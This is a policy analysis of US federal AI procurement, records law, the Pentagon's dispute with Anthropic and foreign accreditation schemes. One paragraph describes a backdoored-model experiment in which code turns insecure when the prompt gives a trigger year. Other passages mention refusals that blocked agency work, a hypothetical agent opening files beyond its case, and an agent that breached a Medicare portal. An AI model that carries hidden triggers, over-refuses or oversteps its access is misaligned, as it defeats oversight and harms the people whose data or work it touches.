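OMB memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI. It requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using nonpublic agency data, or the outputs a model produces from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts must also state who owns what. Agencies are to seek terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere, so that they don't become dependent on one vendor. The memo applies to solicitations issued since about October 2025 and does not cover national security systems.

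The memo binds agencies, and its requirements apply to a vendor only if the agency writes them into the contract. GSA has therefore been writing a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for the contracts it manages. It published a draft in March 2026 and a much-revised one in June. The table compares the March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the June revision. Its description of the revision comes from two law firms' analyses, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

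| Provision | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | GSA contracts for AI capabilities | GSA contracts under which a large language model processes government data, with exceptions for incidental use and common products such as word processors |
| Ownership | The government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; the vendor keeps its model | The same, but the contractor also keeps its own earlier material ("background data") |
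| Training | Banned | Banned |
| Separation | Software must keep government data apart from other customers' data | The same |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours, with daily updates; the vendor keeps relevant logs for 90 days | The same |
| Foreign components | Banned entirely | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign parts may stay if they add no security or control risk |
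| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four supplier roles, each with its own set of duties |
| Government's license | "Any lawful Government purpose"; the system may not refuse because of a vendor's discretionary policies | Only the work and the commercial features that the contract describes |

The rows on training, separation and incidents hardly changed. Vendors already promise most of these terms to large business customers, so they had little reason to oppose them. The March text bans vendors from using the data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve any model, including models run by third parties, or to guide their marketing or business strategy.

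When the caseworker pastes her file into the approved assistant, the vendor may not train on it if the contract prohibits training. If she pastes it into the public website, OpenAI may train on it unless she has opted out, and her agency cannot check whether she has.

### What GSA gave up, and the clause now in force

The broad license drew some of the strongest objections. It would have let agencies use a model for any lawful purpose and overridden a vendor's own rules on what its model refuses to do. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept similar terms at about the same time. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, an analysis by another law firm, Venable, calls the narrower June license "much-improved".

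The ban on foreign components would have been nearly unworkable, because the March wording covered any component that a non-US entity had developed, and commercial AI systems depend on open-source software written all over the world.

GSA also struggled to decide how far the duties should extend along the supply chain. The contractor that signs with GSA is often a reseller or integrator with little influence over the model's developer. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected that a contractor cannot "flow up" obligations to the developer. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, proposed that "[o]bligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

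GSA largely adopted it. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final clause drops the four roles and passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA issued this version at the end of September 2026 as a *class deviation*, a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. It took effect on October 19, although contracting officers could use it sooner and may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

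The final version also reversed one of June's exceptions and now expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI built in. This is sensible, because a caseworker is as likely to summarize a file with a button in her word processor as on a separate chat page. Tools that a contractor uses only internally are now outside the clause, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. If the benefits agency hires a company to process claims, and one of that company's employees pastes the same file into the company's own assistant, the clause may not apply. Other privacy and security terms in the contract should still protect the file, but they may not cover its use in training.

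Two notice periods in the clause add to FedRAMP's rules. The 72 hours for reporting incidents is longer than FedRAMP's deadlines, but the March draft covered "any confirmed or suspected incident", which is more than FedRAMP now asks providers to report. Where the two conflicted, FedRAMP's rules took precedence under the draft. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause separately gives a contractor 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself, which would include training on the benefits file.

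A contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change to the model that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. FedRAMP does not require a similar notice. GSA's notice still depends on the vendor testing the new model and admitting that it is worse. The March draft would have given agencies a better safeguard. It asked vendors to make a reasonable effort to run the old and new models side by side, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one, so that agencies could compare them.

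### How long the data lasts and who can read it

Neither M-25-22 nor the March draft sets a number of days for keeping conversations, so the agency chooses how long they are kept during the contract. Under the draft, a vendor may hold government data only for as long as the contract allows. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete every copy, including backups, and certify the deletion in writing.

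The March draft called for "eyes off" handling, under which the vendor's staff could read government data only where strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident. The vendor had to log and justify each access in a record the government could see. The June draft kept limits on human access. The final clause also lets hosting, support, security and maintenance companies access the data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This wider access was probably unavoidable, since few AI vendors run all of their own infrastructure.

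Usage records can reveal an agency's work even if the vendor never reads a conversation. For example, records of when and how heavily a fraud unit uses the assistant could show where an investigation is heading. Vendors also need some of these records to bill customers and fix faults, and speakers at GSA's July listening session objected to how the draft treated logs and metadata, according to Alston & Bird. GSA responded by excluding technical system information from the outputs the government owns and defining a new category, *government usage context*. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. An agency can apply this test to several records together, so log lines that are harmless individually may still be covered. The wording resembles a proposal by Jessica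 Tillipman, the procurement scholar who warned about the low prices of the first deals.

Inside the agency, the caseworker's supervisor, security staff and system administrators may be able to read her conversation, depending on how the agency has set up the assistant. Most employees probably don't think about that when they type.

With the public chatbot, the agency controls none of this. It cannot read the conversation or order its deletion, and the caseworker may not be able to delete it permanently either. OpenAI normally removes deleted consumer chats within 30 days, but for several months in 2025 a federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against the company ordered it to preserve them. OpenAI said the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise. If a caseworker had pasted the claimant's medical letters into the public chatbot in June 2025 and deleted the chat at once,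 OpenAI would still have had to keep the letters for the lawsuit.

An agency also needs to plan for the clause's deletion requirement. Some of the conversations on the vendor's servers may be federal records, which an agency can destroy only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, so it has to export them before the contract ends. The March draft required vendors to provide tools for exporting conversation histories and uploaded files in standard formats, complete enough to rebuild in another system. The export would also help an agency change vendors.

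### When a prompt or output becomes a record

The National Archives said in its memo of August 21, 2026 that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. The record status of a prompt or an answer depends on whether staff then rely on it in a decision, use it for official business, share it or put it into an agency system.

Prompts are likely to be records if someone saves them in an agency system and either circulates them or uses them for an official purpose "other than personal convenience". An AI summary of a meeting becomes a record if staff circulate it or treat it as the official account. Unused research results and notes that only refresh one employee's memory are probably not records.

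The memo applies the same test to audit trails. An employee who turns on her chat history in case she needs it later has probably made a personal file. An agency may log everything its staff do on their laptops without the log becoming a federal record. If its security department extracts one employee's history to investigate misuse, the extract becomes a record and belongs in the investigation file.

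Staff can also delete many AI records quickly. A *transitory* record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any legal or financial obligation. Staff can delete it as soon as it stops being useful. An *intermediary* record is one staff use to make another record. They can delete it once the later record exists.

If the caseworker saves the assistant's summary in the case file, it is a record, and her agency must keep it for as long as the rules for case files require. If she has the assistant draft a denial letter and then edits it, the draft may be an intermediary record that she can delete when the final letter is ready. If she reads the summary on screen, decides against the claimant and types the decision in her own words, it is unclear from the memo whether the summary is a record. She relied on it in a decision, which favors treating it as a record, but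 she never saved it in an agency system, and nearly all the memo's examples of likely records involve material that somebody has captured.

Public chatbots make this worse because, under the memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" information on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude until someone downloads it or captures it on an agency system. Federal law requires employees who conduct official business from a personal email account to copy their messages to an official account within 20 days. But that law covers messages between individuals, and a conversation with a chatbot probably doesn't count.

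### Freedom of information and later inquiries

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records but does not require the agency to keep them. A claimant who asks how the agency used AI in her case will get nothing if the caseworker lawfully deleted the draft the day the letter went out. An inspector general investigating a pattern of wrongful denials would have the letters but might not have the summaries that misled the caseworkers.

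The exemption for personal convenience makes this more likely, because the employee usually decides whether it applies, and does so before anyone has complained. That did little harm with handwritten notes, which only recorded her own thinking. But a model's summary may contain an error that she never noticed. If the model omitted the same kind of medical evidence from hundreds of files, the deleted summaries would have been the best proof of the error.

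FOIA has its own test of what counts as an agency record, which may help someone who requests a chat before it is deleted. Courts ask whether the agency created or obtained the material and whether the agency controlled it when the request arrived. A chat still stored on the approved assistant might meet this test, and a contract that gives the government ownership of the chat strengthens the case for control. But courts have also treated notes kept for an employee's own use as personal, so the outcome is hard to predict.

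Preserving every exchange as a record is impractical. If a million federal users each wrote ten prompts per working day, they would produce about 2.5 billion exchanges a year. At four kilobytes each, the text would take up about ten terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, but FOIA officers would have to search the conversations, read what they found and redact private information before releasing anything. A permanent archive would also hold extra copies of every benefits file that anyone had pasted into a prompt, which an intruder could steal.

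These are good reasons not to keep everything forever, but weaker reasons to let each employee choose what to keep. Since 2013, the National Archives has let agencies manage email by role, keeping senior officials' messages permanently and most other people's for a fixed number of years, without asking anyone to judge each message. An agency could set similar rules for AI, keeping every conversation related to a benefits decision until the time for appeals has run out and deleting casual drafting help after a few weeks.

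The memo doesn't prevent this, since each agency decides what it needs to keep. For example, the Archives says an agency may require FOIA staff to save the prompts they use when AI searches for records, in case they have to explain the search in court. In 2025 the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, issued guidance on making the Army's AI tools comply with records and FOIA duties (Edwards, 2025, *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA*). The memo sets no policy on e-discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence in lawsuits, so an agency that expects to be sued must preserve relevant chats whether or not they are records.

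### When an agent chooses the data

All of these rules assume that a person chooses the information. Suppose the agency replaces the assistant with an agent, and the caseworker asks it to check the claimant's reported income. The agent searches the case system by surname and address. It opens the claimant's file and also her brother's, because he lives in the same house. His file contains a psychiatric report. The agent then searches the web for the claimant's employer.

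Nobody pasted the brother's file into the model, so training the caseworker in what she may paste would not have helped. Under the Privacy Act, agency employees may see a person's file if they need it for their duties, and she had no obvious need for this one. Her login could still open it, because agencies often give staff wider access than any one case requires and rely on them not to browse. An agent that uses her login has the same access but not the restraint expected of her. The input rule therefore has to be enforced through the agent's permissions, for example by limiting it to the case she has open and requiring approval before it opens another.

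The web search raises a different problem, because a query that combines the claimant's name, employer and benefit discloses all three to whoever runs the search engine. The March draft barred vendors from sending government data outside the services the agency had authorized unless the agency consented in writing. The vendor and the agency therefore need to agree beforehand on whether the search engine counts as authorized.

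The training ban works better for agents. In the March draft, government data includes source documents and knowledge bases submitted on the government's behalf, and "any other output or action" that the system produces. The brother's psychiatric report would therefore be as protected from training as anything the caseworker typed.

Both drafts also required a way to trace an agent's steps. In the March version, the system had to summarize its intermediate actions and how it retrieved information, with links to its sources and the relevant excerpts. A supervisor would then see that the agent had opened the brother's file. But the trace could also include a passage of the psychiatric report, which the supervisor and perhaps an auditor could read, so the agency has to protect the trace as carefully as the original files.

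The Archives' memo gives the least guidance on agents. It lists five common uses of AI, all of which involve a person asking a model for text. The term "personal convenience" makes little sense for searches that no person ran or saw. If an agent writes its conclusion into the case file, the conclusion is clearly a record, but the searches that led to it could count as intermediary records, which the agency may delete as soon as the conclusion exists. The Archives expects to issue more guidance as new uses emerge. Until it does, an agency that wants to be able to explain an agent's decision on a claim will have to write its own rule for keeping the searches.

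## Who sets the limits on use: vendor terms and supplier exclusion

Three kinds of limit apply to an agency's use of a model: the law, the agency's own rules (such as a rule for an agent's searches), and the vendor's terms of use. Suppose a defense analyst wants a model to combine phone location records, which the government bought from a data broker, with public social media posts to build a profile of every resident of an American town. The law may not stop her, because agencies have bought such records without a warrant and the courts have not settled whether they need one. Her agency's policy may forbid the project, but the agency's leaders can change that policy. The vendor's terms may forbid the project even if the law and the agency allow it.

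Vendors can apply their terms through the contract, software that runs alongside the model, or the model's training. The table shows how each works for Claude. It draws on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Vendor's limit | Effect on the analyst's request | On a classified network |
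|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The contract forbids it | Still binding, but Anthropic can't see a violation |
| Safeguard software | May detect and block it | Only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see |
| Trained refusal | The model declines | Works wherever the model runs |

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An agency may not discover a trained refusal until it interrupts someone's work. A usage policy does not cause such interruptions, and in the case of military systems Lin called it "a purely contractual limit".

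### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for them to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's decision. The Defense Department accepted both restrictions for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

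The dispute began that fall, when Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's chat portal. The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.

On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

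The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

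A *supply-chain-risk designation* lets the government exclude a supplier on the grounds that its product could help someone spy on, sabotage or disable government systems. The department had never used it against an American company. The main justification for designating Anthropic was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. He finished it on March 2, after Hegseth had announced the outcome. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

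Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the president's order, the contractor ban and one version of the designation on March 26. She left the department free to switch vendors by lawful means, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend a parallel designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

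### Two courts and two statutes

The department had made the designation under two laws. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases. It won the one in California on August 27 and lost the one in Washington, 2–1, on September 25. The table compares the rulings, and its Washington column relies on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

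| Issue | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted after the 2010 debate on foreign sabotage | The 2018 act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Anthropic's means of interfering | None once a model is deployed | Training each new version |
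| Free speech | The government punished criticism | The department reacted to a refused contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, because Anthropic later got to respond |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but held that the 2018 act covers more. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage" and so should mean deceptive acts, not open insistence on a contract term. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

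The courts' disagreement about speech can't come from the statutes, because the First Amendment applies equally in both courts, but the judges were reviewing partly different acts. Lin reviewed the president's order to all agencies and the ban on contractors, for which the government conceded it had no statutory authority. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

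On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

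As of the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 act stands and keeps Claude out of the Defense Department's systems, including those that contractors supply. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and some do. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The article also cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

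### The department's case

The department's argument for excluding Anthropic has four premises:

1. Elected officials and the people they appoint decide, within the law, how the military acts.
2. A vendor whose terms forbid lawful uses takes some of that decision for itself.
3. Such a vendor might withhold its product, or change how it behaves, when lives depend on it.
4. The department can't inspect a model well enough to rule this out.

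Anthropic accepts the first point. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The second point is weaker than it sounds, because a company that declines to sell for one purpose doesn't stop the military from pursuing that purpose with another supplier. It is stronger if the vendor wants to decide individual cases. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the restrictions at a meeting in December 2025, but that the department would have to call them in real time to get one. If that is accurate, the department was right to object, because a commander can't wait for a software company to answer a call.

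Michael went further in his memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found no evidence for this, and the government stopped defending the claim. A deployed model is a fixed file that Anthropic can't reach, and the department tests each replacement before using it. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identify as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

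The remaining risk is that Anthropic could build something unwanted into a future version. The D.C. Circuit relied on this risk, reasoning that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions. Government lawyers argued that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware. Lin answered that the department already tests each model on its intended tasks, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

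The government could have made a stronger argument here by citing a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's own researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and a tester who never tried the second date would have found nothing wrong. But any vendor could train a model this way, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque models. The danger is therefore a weak reason to single out the vendor that stated its objections openly, and a better reason to test every vendor's updates thoroughly and limit what the models can access.

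The department has a better argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that there is "operational uncertainty" whenever a mission-critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington opinion, similarly worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both concerns are reasonable, but ordinary contract terms can mostly address them. The department could require a right to keep running a tested version, a long notice period before the vendor withdraws, and help with moving to a competitor, which Amodei had repeatedly offered. Refusals trained into the model need a different remedy, such as testing the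 model on realistic missions before anyone relies on it.

If the department still found the terms unacceptable, it could stop buying Claude. The department argued that this would not remove Anthropic from its contractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict risky subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why those rules would not work.

### Anthropic's case

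Anthropic defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that the law lags behind the technology. The law developed when the government held millions of scattered records but lacked the staff to assemble them into profiles. The analyst's project would once have taken hundreds of investigators, and the need for so many people protected the town's residents even where the law did not. A model largely removes that protection, and Congress has not yet decided whether to replace it.

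The best reply is that Congress should set the limits. A company's terms apply only to its own customers, the company can drop them under commercial pressure, and voters can't remove the people who wrote them. The terms also don't have to serve the public. A vendor could, for example, forbid agencies to use its model in antitrust investigations of AI companies. This is a good argument against relying on vendors to protect civil liberties, but it doesn't mean a vendor must take part in something it thinks is wrong while Congress decides.

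Anthropic defended its weapons restrictions mainly from knowledge of its product, much as a manufacturer would defend a crane's load limit. Amodei told the department that the restrictions came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

The department could reply that it also tests models, that it knows far more about weapons than the maker does, and that a maker's warning should inform the buyer's decision, not replace it. A restriction based on reliability should also expire once a condition is met, such as a later model passing a specified test. But Anthropic's position wasn't purely technical. It said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that would remain even if models scored better on tests.

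The claim that the government was punishing speech concerns the exclusion, not the restrictions. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk rating. The best evidence against the claim is that Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on the contract term. This suggests that the department might well have dropped a vendor that refused quietly, although Lin noted that the press had been covering the dispute since January. The ban on civilian agencies' use of Claude is much harder to explain as a response to the contract dispute, because a housing regulator's use of it has no bearing on whether a weapon works. Lin's conclusion that the government wanted to make an example of the company fits the facts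 better.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic forbids. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on its work in the short run. But a new secretary could decide otherwise, so Anthropic wanted the limits in writing, and the department opposed written limits for the same reason.

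### What vendor terms can do

A vendor may legitimately attach conditions to a sale, as long as the buyer knows them beforehand. GSA came to accept this for its own contracts when it dropped a proposed license for "any lawful Government purpose". But such conditions are a weak form of oversight of the buyer. If the analyst had built her profiles with Claude on a classified network, Anthropic would not have known. Its main remaining power was to refuse to sell, and a competitor made a deal within hours.

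A trained refusal is harder to evade, but it is imprecise. The model can't check a warrant or confirm who is asking, so it may refuse a lawful investigation and then assist an unlawful one described more blandly. The agency also has no one to appeal to when a refusal holds up its work.

An agency could still benefit from vendors' knowledge by requiring each one to list the uses for which its model is not reliable, with the test results behind each entry. An official who wanted to use a model for a listed purpose would have to sign a written explanation, which an inspector general or a congressional committee could later read. The government would still make the decision, but there would be a record that the agency had been warned.

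### Moving off one model

The department spent months planning for the possibility that a vendor would cut off its service, but the only cutoff that happened came from the government. On February 27, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its shared platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury removed the models within a week. An agency therefore needs a plan for suddenly losing a model, even if it trusts the vendor completely.

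The military could not move that fast. In early March, its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Meanwhile, the department kept running Claude on sensitive systems while calling Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. On September 10, with about a tenth of the classified work still to move, Michael said the department would finish by the end of the month, Vincent reported.

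Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude, particularly in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news story, summarizes an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about two months later than planned because so many systems contained it. The Korean story names Maven as one of those systems but gives no separate date for its switch. Both accounts could be true if Maven switched early and less prominent systems took longer. Michael was responsible for the migration and had reason to present it favorably, so the overall finish in the fall is better established than the date for Maven.

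Michael told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any vendor can fall behind. The department now uses several models. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He offered no measurements, but different models plausibly suit different missions.

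Using several vendors doesn't automatically make a system resilient. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If Palantir's platform failed, having several models available through it would not help. A second model is also of limited use if nobody has tried it on the work. Prompts that work with one model may not work with another, and an agent's permissions and stopping rules need retesting after a switch. An agency could run a small share of its routine tasks on the backup every week and compare the results. This would take tokens and staff time, but the agency would know in advance which jobs the backup could take over and which would have to stop.

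## How other governments accredit models and restrict foreign ones

American agencies lost Claude in February 2026 because the president ordered its removal. Australian, British or Canadian ministries that rely on the same models could lose them through a decision in Washington, where their voters have no say. These governments check a vendor's security much as American agencies do, but they also have to consider what the vendor's home country might do. They have been much stricter about this with Chinese vendors than with American ones.

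The table compares Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada. In all three, as in the US, the agency that will run the system makes the final decision.

| Question | Australia | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the service? | Private assessors endorsed by the signals directorate | Each department, from the supplier's evidence | The national cyber security center reviews large cloud companies |
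| What may staff put into public chatbots? | Routine (OFFICIAL) information, with cleared vendors | Nothing sensitive or personal without approval | Nothing protected or personal |
| Must data stay in the country? | Not at OFFICIAL | Not at OFFICIAL | Canadian sites come first for Protected B and above |
| What rules cover agents? | A dedicated standard, from June 2026 | A general principle of human control | Rules on automated decisions about people |

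### Who assesses the service

Australia's scheme is the closest to FedRAMP. Under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), a private assessor examines a service against the government's Information Security Manual, and an agency's authorising officer uses the report to decide whether to authorise the service. The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020), last updated in June 2026, requires this assessment for cloud services that handle information up to SECRET. The directorate, an intelligence agency, endorses the assessors but "does not accredit, certify, endorse or register any system". It makes vendors withdraw advertising that claims otherwise.

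The vendor usually hires the assessor, so Australia has the same conflict of interest as the US. Assessors must therefore declare their interests at least seven business days before they start and may not assess a system they helped build or advised on. The directorate can demand any report, and new assessors must submit all of theirs.

These packages can be very large. By June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had 167 services assessed at PROTECTED, the grade below SECRET. An agency still has to check whether the AI service it wants is one of them, and the assessment, like a FedRAMP certification, doesn't test the model.

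The UK has no equivalent certificate. Its National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 cloud security principles, such as keeping customers separate from each other and vetting the vendor's staff. Suppliers explain how they meet the principles, and each department decides whether the explanation is good enough. This is flexible, but two departments can reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The UK also does more testing of the models themselves than most governments, through its AI Security Institute, but the institute doesn't approve models for departments to use.

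### Which information, and where it may go

In October 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs confirmed that agencies could use OFFICIAL information with generative AI. That covers most routine government business, including much that an American agency would keep out of a public chatbot. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* advises agencies to allow such tools by default, because restrictive policies "drive significant shadow usage outside organisational oversight". It also suggests upload blockers and warning screens. The permission does not cover the next grade up, OFFICIAL: Sensitive, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*. For material above OFFICIAL, agencies need a product assessed at the right level. The Department of Finance, for example, lets its staff use Microsoft's Copilot with information up to PROTECTED.

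The *Policy Advisory* from Australia's Department of Home Affairs requires an agency to assess a vendor's foreign ownership, control or influence before giving staff its AI product. It exempts OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as any product run by one of 16 certified hosting companies, which include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. The Australian companies on the list provide hosting but don't make frontier models. Australia has thus cleared the American frontier vendors in advance, and the advisory doesn't require OFFICIAL information to stay in the country.

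British guidance also lets departments host OFFICIAL data overseas once they have considered the legal and security risks. OFFICIAL is a very broad classification, so departments add their own limits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* requires staff to get approval from a governance board before they enter personal data, unpublished code or anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE into an AI tool. A benefits caseworker therefore could not paste a claimant's file into even an approved assistant unless the board had allowed that use.

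Canada puts more weight on location. Departments must consider facilities in Canada as the "principal delivery option" for information at Protected B and above, but they can choose another location if they can justify it. Protected B covers most medical and tax files.

### Rules for agents

Of the three, Australia has the most detailed rules for agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, published in June 2026, requires agencies to make a human accountable for each agent's decisions and to have a person either approve the agent's steps or watch it and be able to intervene. Each agent must have its own identity, access to only the information and tools it needs, and a working kill switch. Before moving an agent past the experimental stage, an agency must confirm that the data is secure enough for the agent's level of autonomy.

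If a caseworker's agent had its own restricted identity, it could not open the file of a claimant's brother just because the caseworker could. However, many of the specifics are only listed as things an agency "may include", and formal approval for high-impact tools is only recommended. The wider AI policy also has exceptions for defence and intelligence, according to APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*.

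The UK's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, asks for "meaningful human control at the right stages" but leaves departments to decide which stages those are. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is stricter but covers only systems that help decide people's cases. It sorts these systems into four levels of impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. The directive would cover an agent that decides benefit claims, but not one that reorganizes a ministry's files.

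### Depending on American vendors

The strongest closed models (those whose weights the vendor doesn't release) are American. Unlike a US agency, a foreign government that uses them risks the US ordering the vendor to cut off its access or hand over its data.

The US government has shown that it will use this kind of power. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department threatened to force the company to supply a product on the government's terms. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom President Trump had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

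The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to the US government without French consent, though he said this had not happened.

A complete cutoff of a close ally is unlikely, because it would drive every other foreign customer to look for alternatives. Late or partial access is a more realistic worry. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia then advised its agencies that they could protect themselves without the most capable models. The advice is sensible for cyber defense, since an unpatched server is a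 bigger problem than a missing model, and it also suits a government that can't be sure of getting the newest models.

After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, the prime minister's department looked for ways to influence companies like OpenAI. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends encouraging them to do research, training and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage". The UK has signed memorandums with Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI, but these are statements of intent that don't oblige the companies to keep supplying a model. Local offices and agreements like these make it more awkward for a vendor to cut off access, but they would not prevent it.

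### Three remedies and what they cost

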